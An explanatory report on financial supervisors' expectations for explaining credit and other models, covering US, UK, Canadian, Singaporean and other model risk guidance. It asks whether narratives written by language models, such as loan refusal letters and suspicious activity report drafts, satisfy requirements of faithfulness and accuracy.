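# What Financial Supervisors Require of Model Explanations, and Whether Narratives Written by Language Models Qualify

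## What an explanation of a model is, and who is owed one

Banks and other lenders use models, which are formulas or programs that turn data about a customer or a market into an estimate. These estimates help decide who gets credit, how much capital a bank holds against losses, and which transactions to check for signs of crime. Some models fit on a single page, but others are machine-learning systems with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading those numbers. An explanation of a model is an account, for a person, of why the model produced a particular result or how it works in general. Several kinds of people can ask a financial firm for an explanation, and firms have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to write the text.

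Suppose a woman asks her bank for a car loan, and the bank turns her down because its scoring model puts her below the cut-off. In the same week, the bank's monitoring software flags her account for a run of cash deposits. Three people now each want a different explanation.

A bank examiner wants to know whether the scoring model is sound. The examiner works for a supervisor, a public authority that examines financial firms and can require them to change their practices. Much of the job is reviewing the firm's model risk management (MRM), its process for building, checking, approving and monitoring models. In MRM, conceptual soundness means that a model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose, and effective challenge means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get the model changed. A single refused car loan matters little to the examiner except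 as a possible sign of a problem with the model.

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and the model's performance across a hundred thousand other people doesn't explain that. A US lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must give the customer an adverse-action notice that states the principal reasons (the main factors behind the decision) specifically and accurately.

The financial-crime investigator wants to know why the account looks suspicious. If it still looks suspicious after a closer review, the bank files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. What led the software to flag the account is only a starting point for that report, because its readers care about the deposits and the people behind them.

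### Law, commentary and advice

The applicant's claim rests on a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the Act, as published by govinfo, a lender's statement of reasons is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, with the notice provisions in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), itself a rule, states that regulations, unlike supervisory guidance, create binding legal obligations.

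The legal status of official commentary is less clear. The CFPB publishes a paragraph-by-paragraph interpretation of Regulation B, and explains in its introduction that a lender that follows the interpretation in good faith is protected from civil liability under the Act. This gives lenders a strong reason to treat the commentary as law, although it seems closer to what the Federal Reserve calls an interpretive rule, which has no force of law on its own and must derive from a statute or regulation. The Federal Reserve declined to take a position in the long-running debate over how far such rules are binding. The sample refusal letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* offer lenders similar protection. Lenders may design their own forms, but using the Bureau's properly satisfies the regulation.

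The examiner's question rests mostly on guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. In a footnote, they added that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk.

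So an examiner cannot criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance, but can criticize it for an unsafe practice and cite the guidance as an example of a safe one. One commenter on the 2021 rule thought this distinction difficult for "human beings to parse in practice". The Federal Reserve disagreed, and *§ 262.7 Use of supervisory guidance* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, still included the distinction in 2026. The commenter had a point, at least from a bank's perspective, because a criticism that cites the guidance looks a lot like a criticism for ignoring it.

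The meaning of "unsafe" therefore matters a good deal. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) defines the term for the purposes of those two agencies' enforcement powers. According to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the definition, in effect since November 2, requires both a departure from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and financial damage, such as likely material harm to the institution or a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund. On that wording, a bank's inability to explain a model would not be enough by itself, because an examiner would also have to connect it to such damage.

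### Explainability and interpretability

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes explainability from interpretability, two words that many people use interchangeably. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended refusing an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, such as how it arrived at that recommendation. On this usage, an interpretable model is always explainable, but an explainable model need not be interpretable.

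*AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk from the US standards agency NIST, reverses the two terms, using "explainability" for "how" and "interpretability" for "why". Anyone who reads a Basel paper alongside an American technical one has to check which convention each follows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect further variants. The OECD wants affected customers to have easy-to-understand information about how the outcome came about. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far a person can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. In 2021 the US agencies asked how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which an engineer could answer in terms a borrower would not follow.

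Whichever word one prefers, the property comes in degrees. A supervisor who assesses a model may end up at "yes, to a certain extent", and how much is enough depends on the use and on who is asking. (The FSI paper goes on to propose accepting less explainability for better performance in some uses, under safeguards.)

A global explanation describes which inputs matter across everyone the bank scores, and in which direction. A local explanation identifies the inputs that drove one output. The examiner mostly needs a global explanation, and the refused applicant needs a local one. A good global explanation does not guarantee a good local one, since a factor that hardly matters on average can cause a particular applicant to be refused.

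The workings of a small decision tree, or of a formula that adds up points, supply both. For a deep neural network, somebody has to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is computed or written after the decision by something other than the process that made it. Post-hoc explanations are useful and often unavoidable, but whether they match the process they describe can always be questioned.

### A scorecard worked by hand

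The most common post-hoc explanation in lending is a feature attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered a model's output. The idea is easiest to see in an additive scorecard, which needs no post-hoc method. Suppose the bank uses one with four factors (the numbers here are invented). Each factor earns points, and the bank approves anyone whose points total 200 or more, but the applicant has only 180.

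| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 55 | 70 | −15 | 90 | −35 |
| Share of card limits in use | 30 | 52 | −22 | 58 | −28 |
| Income | 60 | 48 | +12 | 55 | +5 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 34 | +1 | 38 | −3 |
| Total | 180 | 204 | −24 | 241 | −61 |

Explaining the refusal requires comparing her points with a reference. She earned 55 points for her payment record, more than for her length of residence, but the payment record still hurt her because other people earn more for theirs. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable references for choosing the reasons in a notice. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or furthest below the average of all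 applicants. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results.

Here the two methods give different leading reasons. Her card use comes first when she is compared with people who narrowly passed, but when she is compared with all applicants, her payment record comes first and length of residence is a faint third. Both lists are correct. The first shows roughly what kept her from passing, and the second how she differs from the usual applicant. A notice that gives only the reasons does not show which comparison the lender used. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference near the approval line because a notice is supposed to explain why the lender denied the application rather than approving it.

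SHAP, a widely used attribution method, would produce the same differences as the table if given the same reference group. It averages each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. In an additive scorecard, the order makes no difference. But suppose the bank deducts a further 20 points when an applicant has both heavy card use and a poor payment record. If we start from a reference applicant with neither problem and switch the two factors to the real applicant's values one at a time, the second change triggers the whole deduction. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so SHAP assigns 10 points to each. The equal split is a reasonable convention for sharing a joint effect, but it comes from SHAP rather than from the model.

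Another common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for those copies. Both methods can misdescribe a complicated model.

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output, rather than apportioning the output among them. If the scorecard awards 55 points for card use to people who use less than 30% of their limits, the applicant would have scored 205 with that lower use, and the bank could write, "If you had been using less than 30% of your card limits, we would have approved the loan." A change that the affected person can make and that would alter the decision is called recourse. Not every counterfactual offers recourse. "If you had not missed those payments two years ago, we would have approved the loan" may be just as true, but the applicant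 can do nothing about it except wait.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the bank's letter cites insufficient income, although income was her best factor, above average on either comparison. Most readers would believe the letter, because they expect low income to lead to a refusal. The letter is plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, but it lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision.

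A true reason can also make little sense to the applicant. In its commentary, the CFPB gives the example of "age of automobile", whose connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, and tells lenders to disclose it anyway if it was an actual reason for the denial. American credit law therefore requires the true reason even when a false one would sound more sensible. Shanklin and colleagues recount that this is partly to prevent discrimination, since a lender free to offer any innocuous reason could use it to hide a forbidden one.

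With the scorecard in view, whether a reason is faithful is nearly a matter of fact, but the answer can depend on the test. Take "payment record" as a reason for this refusal. If the applicant had the payment record of someone who just passed, her total would rise to 195 and the bank would still refuse her, so by this test the refusal did not depend on her payment record. But if the average person who just passed had her payment record, that person's total would drop from 204 to 189 and they would fail, so by this test her record was enough to make a borderline application fail. Card use is a faithful reason by both tests, because the same swaps would raise the applicant's total to 202, a pass, and lower the average person's to 182, a fail.

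Shanklin and colleagues show that published measures of faithfulness differ in much this way and can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to an ambiguity in bare lists of reasons. Such a list may mean that the decision depended on these factors or that these factors suffice for it, and one has to choose a reading before testing anything. They think firm judgments are possible once someone has chosen a reading and defended it for the setting. That seems right, and it means that a bank that calls its explanations "faithful" has said rather little until it names the test.

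### Four things people call an LLM narrative

A generated narrative is prose that an LLM writes to explain a decision or a case. People use the term for texts that look alike but have little else in common.

In the loan refusal example, the scorecard produces the total, software computes the differences in the table, and an LLM turns them into sentences. Errors can enter in two ways. The numbers may misdescribe the model, which cannot happen with the simple scorecard but can with a neural network. Or the prose may misdescribe the numbers, say by dropping card use or adding a remark about income. A checker therefore needs to compare the numbers with the model and the prose with the numbers. For notices, the CFPB prohibits both kinds of error in the prose. The reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.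 A notice may, however, say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. LLMs tend to write more than that, which adds claims to check.

Now suppose the bank never scored her, because its policy is to refuse anyone with a bankruptcy on file. The CFPB requires the lender to disclose that specific factor. An LLM can explain the refusal from the written rule and the record of which rule applied, without any attribution, and a checker can compare the explanation with both. The MRM guidance may not apply either, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude deterministic rule-based processes from their definition of a model when no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins them. The applicant has the same right to a reason whether or not the bank used a model.

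A lender could instead give the whole file to an LLM and let it decide. The LLM's explanation of a refusal is called a self-explanation, a term that also covers any visible reasoning it writes before the answer. There is no table of points to check this explanation against, and it comes from the same system as the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that an LLM's output can vary even when the input does not, so asking twice may produce two different explanations. To test an explanation, a tester has to change a fact that it treats as decisive, or one that it never mentions, and see whether the decision changes. LLMs also fit awkwardly into the legal categories. The commentary on Regulation B distinguishes scoring systems from judgmental ones, and for judgmental systems it ties the reasons to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed.

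An LLM may also draft a case report, such as a suspicious activity report (SAR). Participants in an AI roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, listed SARs and corporate credit memoranda among the high-value uses of AI, according to FSOC (2026). For a SAR, an LLM would work from transactions, customer records and an investigator's notes to describe a customer's conduct, so faithfulness to a model's computation is mostly irrelevant. The dates and amounts have to be right, nothing important can be missing, and the suspicion has to follow from the facts. A draft could accurately explain why the monitoring software flagged the cash deposits and still mislead the investigator by leaving out that the money came from the applicant's weekend market stall.

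## US model risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

*Guidance on Model Risk Management*, published by the Federal Reserve and the OCC in April 2011, was for fifteen years the main document US bank examiners used to judge whether a scoring model was sound. Bankers still call it SR 11-7, after its number in the Federal Reserve's series of supervision letters. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text that does not cover generative AI, which includes the language models that write narratives.

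### What the agencies asked for in 2011

The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies also said a model has three components: one brings in the data, one turns the data into estimates, and a reporting component translates the estimates into useful business information. In the car loan example, the reporting component is whatever turns 180 points into a line on a loan officer's screen. Model risk meant the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused "outputs and reports", so a correct model could still create risk if somebody misread its output.

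The agencies' main remedy was effective challenge, which they thought depended on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a validator at the bank notices that the scorecard takes points away from people who use most of their card limit but pay it off every month. The validator needs enough training to see that this is odd, no bonus that depends on the model's launch, and enough standing to get the scorecard changed over the head of lending's objections.

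Validation had three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, a validator reviewed the model's design and the developers' evidence for it, including why they chose these four factors and these data, and how the score changed when one input moved slightly or took an extreme value. Ongoing monitoring checked whether the model still worked as customers and products changed, partly by comparing its results with those of other models (benchmarking). Outcomes analysis compared predictions with what actually happened. If the bank expected 4 in 100 borrowers scoring between 200 and 210 to default, and 7 in 100 did, something was wrong, even if the developers' reasoning had seemed good.

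The agencies wanted all of these checks because each one misses some problems. A model can predict well for years because of a coincidence in the data, and only a review of its design would reveal that. In lending, outcomes analysis is incomplete because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

They also wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its assumptions and its limits. This was the closest SR 11-7 came to requiring an explanation. In effect, it required a written global explanation for readers such as examiners or newly hired validators.

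### Explainability in the OCC's 2021 handbook

A bank could meet that documentation standard for a scorecard in a few pages. For a neural network, it could describe the architecture, training data and test results at length without explaining why the model ranked one applicant above another.

In August 2021, the OCC addressed explainability in the model risk booklet of the *Comptroller's Handbook*, its manual for examiners. The booklet described explainability as the extent to which bank staff can reasonably understand an AI system's decision process and results. The level of explainability a bank needed depended on what it used the model for and how risky that use was. The focus on the bank's own staff makes sense in a manual for examiners. If nobody at the bank can tell why a model favors some applicants, nobody there can judge whether the reasons are sensible, as effective challenge requires.

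In the booklet, the OCC also expected banks to manage the risk of AI that falls outside the definition of a model, in proportion to the function the AI supports. An LLM that produces sentences rather than estimates would have fitted this category well, though few banks were thinking about LLMs in 2021.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, rescinded the booklet, along with the 2011 guidance, a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

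### The replacement of April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. It is 12 pages long, down from 21, and narrower, starting with its definitions. A model is now a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories; "mathematical" has been dropped from the list. The new definition also omits the three components of a model, one of which was reporting. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, presumably for the bank. On that reading, a letter that gives a refused applicant the wrong reason would count only if it cost the bank money, for example through a lawsuit.

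Much of the new text concerns materiality, which helps determine how closely a bank should check a model. Materiality depends on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. The bank also judges how important the model's purpose is, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. It then considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which grows with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions. The agencies set no numbered tiers and let each bank decide how to classify its models. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and check whether it has become more material.

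This is a reasonable way to allocate validators' time, but it measures a model's importance to the bank. A car loan scorecard that covers a small share of a very large bank's lending could well be judged immaterial, yet an applicant refused on the basis of that scorecard has the same right to a specific reason as one refused on the basis of the bank's largest mortgage model.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It is relevant to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk, either because their models are numerous and complex or because they do business outside traditional community banking. When the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance, it set a similar threshold at $1 billion. The OCC had already begun to ease the burden on small banks in 2025 by clarifying that community banks did not have to validate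 their models every year.

Only the passage on conceptual soundness bears directly on explanations. The agencies wrote that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. For example, a credit model made of several thousand small decision trees has no theory behind any single split for a validator to evaluate. The validator can instead run an attribution method such as SHAP over a year of applications to check whether missed payments lower the score and whether some odd input, such as the hour at which people applied, has a large effect. Another option is to score the same applicants with a simple scorecard and examine the cases where the two models disagree.

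Neither benchmarking nor an interpretability measure provides what a review of theory would have. Benchmarking can show that two models agree without showing why, and they may share a flaw. An interpretability measure is usually a post-hoc explanation, and its value as evidence depends on how faithfully it describes the model. The agencies have in effect allowed a computed explanation to serve as evidence that a model is sound. They did not define "interpretability measure" or suggest any test that one should pass before a validator relies on it. A bank could satisfy itself with a chart of SHAP values that looks sensible, which shows only that the explanation is plausible.

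The agencies kept the guidance on effective challenge almost unchanged, but added that a validation's quality depends on its rigor rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organization. They weakened the guidance on documentation more. It now says that "adequate" documentation helps to support model risk management, for example by aiding continuity of operations and keeping track of recommendations and fixes. It no longer mentions the reader who has never seen the model before. That omission may be the revision's largest loss for anyone interested in explanations, and it is unrelated to AI.

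Banks also buy models from vendors, who may not disclose the code, data or methodology. The agencies hold that the same principles apply to these models. Sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance, then monitoring it and comparing its predictions with outcomes. A bank that has customized a vendor model should be able to document and justify the changes.

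The 2026 guidance does not bind banks. SR 11-7 was also only guidance, but it used "should" on nearly every page. The 2026 text mostly describes what sound practice "involves", and almost its only "should" is in a footnote about systems the guidance does not cover.

### When an LLM only narrates

That footnote excludes generative AI, which produces new content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. The principles still apply to statistical models and other AI.

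If a lender gives the whole application to an LLM and lets it decide, the exclusion plainly applies. It is less clear whether it applies when the scorecard decides and an LLM only writes up the computed differences. The agencies did not address this more cautious arrangement, so what follows is an interpretation of their definitions.

The scorecard is a covered model, and adding an LLM downstream does not change that. The attribution software is borderline. Its output is numerical, but the definition no longer includes the word "mathematical", and a lawyer could call SHAP's basis in game theory either economic or merely mathematical. The classification probably matters little, because a validator who uses the attributions as an interpretability measure has to examine them anyway.

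The LLM falls outside twice over. It is generative, and even without the footnote it produces sentences rather than quantitative estimates. Under the 2011 text it would have been easy to treat the narrator as part of the scorecard's reporting component, so that a misleading narrative was a fault in the model. Under the 2026 text it is a separate tool. (So is the older technology it replaces, a template that prints a stock sentence for each reason code, which the agencies exclude as a rule-based process.)

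Some of the guidance still applies indirectly to the narrative. The agencies warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk if people misuse it, and a loan officer who acts on a false summary of a score is arguably misusing the model. They also ask banks to consider aggregate risk, including anything that could affect several models and their outputs at once. A single LLM that writes up the results of forty models could do this. If a software update made it omit unfavorable factors, the write-ups for all forty models would have the same fault, and none of the models' validations would detect it.

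If the bank validates its scorecard thoroughly but never compares the LLM's letters with the scores, it does not seem to have gone against the main text of the April guidance. Whether it has managed its risks well depends on its general governance, which the footnote covers in one sentence. The letters must still meet Regulation B, which has no exception for generative AI.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

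On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued more specific material for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), officially described as a supervisory framework to support examiners in evaluating banks' use of super intelligence in normal-course business. James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the accompanying bulletin, 2026-54, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). He had also signed the April bulletin.

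The OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for whatever federal law previously called artificial intelligence, plus "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of those technologies. Even a modest machine-learning credit model meets this definition. The name, which the OCC took from an executive order of that autumn, is misleading because writers on AI generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of SI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text.

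The April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the OCC says in a footnote that its framework is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". The April guidance is written for banks, while the framework is for examiners. Newsroom America reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and does not intend it to create new expectations or enforceable standards. The OCC issued the framework alone, so it does not guide examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

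The main idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC would base the classification on consequences, how much agency the bank hands over, and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

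A narrator could be at either end of that scale. If it drafts a summary of a score for a loan officer who has the numbers on the same screen, it is close to the OCC's low-risk drafting assistant. If the same LLM writes to refused applicants and the bank sends the letters without anyone reading them first, the consequences are legal and affect people outside the bank.

The framework has sixteen components, and none has explanation in its title. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows where the subject comes up instead:

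| Topic | What a bank may do or consider | Applied to an LLM that writes refusal letters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | Weigh explainability alongside reversibility, customer impact, autonomy, data sensitivity and other factors | Hard-to-explain wording would be one reason among several for tighter control |
| Model risk management | Treat certain principles as instructive, adapting scope, frequency and independence to systems that vary or update continuously | Retest when the vendor changes the LLM, rather than once a year |
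| Human review | Approve each output before use ("in the loop") or monitor actively with the practical ability to intervene ("on the loop") | A clerk checks every letter, or a supervisor watches the flow and can stop it |
| Compliance | Recognize that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome, while legal duties stay the same | The notice must still give the true principal reasons |
| Documentation | Record what the system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, what data it may reach, and when a human must step in | A written rule that the LLM may restate the computed reasons and add none |

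The right-hand column applies these points to the running example and does not come from the OCC. The OCC uses the word "may" throughout, as in the middle column, and a bank seems very unlikely to fail an examination on that wording alone.

Documentation and auditability also share a component, which the OCC places in a group called assurance, with testing, vendor risk and internal audit. The OCC describes the group's purpose as providing evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. A bank could supply good evidence of this, such as logs showing that a clerk approved every letter, without being able to explain any refusal. Despite its name, "Reporting & Transparency", as Morrison Foerster summarize it, mostly concerns internal reports on use cases, accountable owners and incidents, along with notifications that laws or contracts already require.

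The framework treats explainability as a factor that affects how risky a use is, which is roughly the position the OCC took in 2021. An examiner can ask a bank how well it understands its LLM's outputs, but no federal text describes what a good answer would be.

### The states' playbook

State supervisors addressed generative AI before federal supervisors did. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published an examination playbook with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of these banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the April guidance would have little relevance to them even if it covered generative AI.

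State regulators' AI exam playbook covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November, state regulators were making AI oversight part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks and nonbank firms document their use of AI. A small state-chartered lender may therefore face more specific requests for documentation of its LLM than a national bank would expect from the April guidance.

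### Proportionate relief, or a gap

The agencies present the 2026 revision as regulatory relief, and the OCC's news release (2026) describes it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examination. Rob Nichols, the president of the American Bankers Association, said that the old guidance had created considerable regulatory uncertainty and held back innovation. Banks had struggled to find out whether an LLM counted as a model, and some validation teams were applying annual reviews to systems that changed continuously.

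The exclusion can also be defended on technical grounds. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with actual events, and a paragraph of prose usually isn't a prediction. Under the vendor principles, a bank should understand the data used to develop a product, but the developers of leading LLMs do not fully disclose that data to customers. A bank that took SR 11-7 literally might have concluded that it could not use an LLM for anything important, or might have produced a long validation file that proved very little.

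Critics say guidance is missing where it is most needed. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out AI, and agentic AI in particular, for themselves. Another American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address the risks. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal banking agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat worries that recent policies raising the threshold for supervisory criticism could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

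The exclusion also creates an odd incentive, because a bank that replaces its scorecard with an LLM makes its decisions harder to explain and also moves them outside the scope of the guidance.

How bad the gap is depends partly on what examiners do without guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that they already have usable tools. Examiners now ask about AI in every routine federal examination, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026).

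The agencies did not intend the exclusion to be final. In April they said they would issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned in May, when Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) noted that the OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of advanced AI. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued the request since.

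The case for relief is persuasive for conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis, which are awkward to apply to an LLM when it makes the decision. It is weak for the rest of SR 11-7. A skeptical, independent reviewer who can stop a launch and a description that an outsider can follow are just as useful for an LLM as for a scorecard. The agencies could have kept those two principles for generative AI and dropped the others.

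The case for excluding an LLM is weaker still when it only narrates computed contributions, because its output can be checked against them. A validator can compare a few hundred letters with the contributions and count the mistakes, which is not an especially novel exercise. The agencies excluded such LLMs in April because of the technology they use, but seven months later the OCC was advising its examiners that a bank may classify these systems by their consequences instead.

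## Model risk guidance outside the United States

Supervisors in Britain, Canada and Singapore have issued guidance broad enough to cover an LLM that writes refusal letters. Unlike the US agencies in April 2026, none of them excluded generative AI for being too new.

The British guidance is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually known as SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, wrote it for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Other banks may use it if they find it helpful. *LIAF01/26* (2026), a list of minor amendments, clarifies that a bank does not have to meet the expectations in SS1/23 to get this permission and has 12 months after getting it to comply.

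Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its model risk guideline, *Guideline E-23*, in September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes. It takes effect on May 1, 2027, and applies to all federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. The 2017 version covered only deposit-takers.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its AI risk management guidelines on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls take effect a year later. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on guidance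 for agentic AI, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, covered AI in its Guidance 08/2024. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a guide to the internal models that banks use to calculate capital. In July 2025, the ECB added a section on machine learning to the guide, where it expects such models to be adequately explainable, although Pérez-Cruz and colleagues class the guide among texts that only carry over the international Basel standards.

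| Supervisor | Is generative AI covered? | Is explainability named? | What if nobody can explain the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA (UK) | Not by name, but the definition of a model includes AI with qualitative output | Yes, as a possible factor in a model's complexity rating | The model gets a higher risk rating, and the bank considers limits on its use if validators find significant deficiencies |
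| OSFI (Canada) | Yes, through a broad definition of a model | Yes, at four points in a model's life | The firm may still approve it, with mitigants or a justification |
| MAS (Singapore) | Yes, along with AI agents | Yes, in the 2025 proposal | Controls depend on how much risk the use carries (2025 proposal) |
| FINMA (Switzerland) | AI applications in general | Yes, with deeper checks where a firm must justify decisions to others | FINMA's concern is that nobody can critically assess the results |
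| ECB (euro area) | Only if a bank used it in a capital model | Yes, in the machine-learning section added in 2025 | The supervisor could disallow the model for calculating capital |

MAS consulted on a 2025 draft before issuing its guidelines. *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, lists transparency and explainability among the draft's life-cycle controls. If the final guidelines also treat explainability as a life-cycle control, Singapore's explainability controls will start in October 2028.

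### Is an LLM narrator a model?

Under the American definition, an LLM that turns a scorecard's numbers into a refusal letter is not a model, because it produces sentences rather than quantitative estimates. The definition used by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) covers quantitative methods whose output is "quantitative or qualitative". Several banks pointed out during the consultation that this was broader than SR 11-7, and the PRA replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that it wanted to include recommendation systems and other AI with qualitative output. An LLM that writes refusal letters seems to fit, because it is a statistical method that turns input data into qualitative output, though the PRA was probably not thinking of such letters.

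The PRA would still expect a bank that disputed this to verify that reports based on a model's output are "accurate, complete, informative, and appropriately designed for their intended use". The PRA may have meant internal reports, but a refusal letter written from scorecard results is arguably a report of this kind. In the car loan example, a letter that left out card use would be incomplete, and one that gave income as the reason would be inaccurate. The PRA also counts breaches of law and damage to the bank's reputation among the harms of model risk, so a wrong reason could matter even if the bank lost no money.

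OSFI's definition of a model has three components, much like the definition the US agencies dropped. The third component presents results in a format that is useful to "business lines and control functions". An LLM-written summary for a loan officer fits that description well, but a letter to the applicant fits less well because she belongs to neither group.

Canadian firms asked OSFI whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarizing documents or drafting marketing emails with ChatGPT. OSFI's Munipalle published the regulator's replies in the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*. OSFI did not exempt these uses. It left firms to rate the risk of each one and said its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. A firm may excuse a model from most requirements if its inherent risk is negligible. That would be easy to defend for a model that summarizes documents,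 but much harder for one that writes refusal letters, because OSFI's rating factors include the effect on customers and regulatory risk.

### Explainability as a matter of degree

None of this sets a minimum level of explainability. The PRA lists explainability and interpretability among the factors a bank may consider when it rates a model's complexity. (It defines interpretability as how easily someone can predict what the model will do, which differs from how the FSI and NIST use the term.) The complexity rating helps determine how thoroughly and how often validators examine the model, so a model that is hard to explain may get more scrutiny.

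This works only if banks rate their models properly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) met 21 firms in October 2025 (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). It said in its slides for those meetings that some firms' inventories did not match their own policies (*Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, 2025). For example, a policy might require at least a medium complexity rating for AI models, while the inventory listed them as low.

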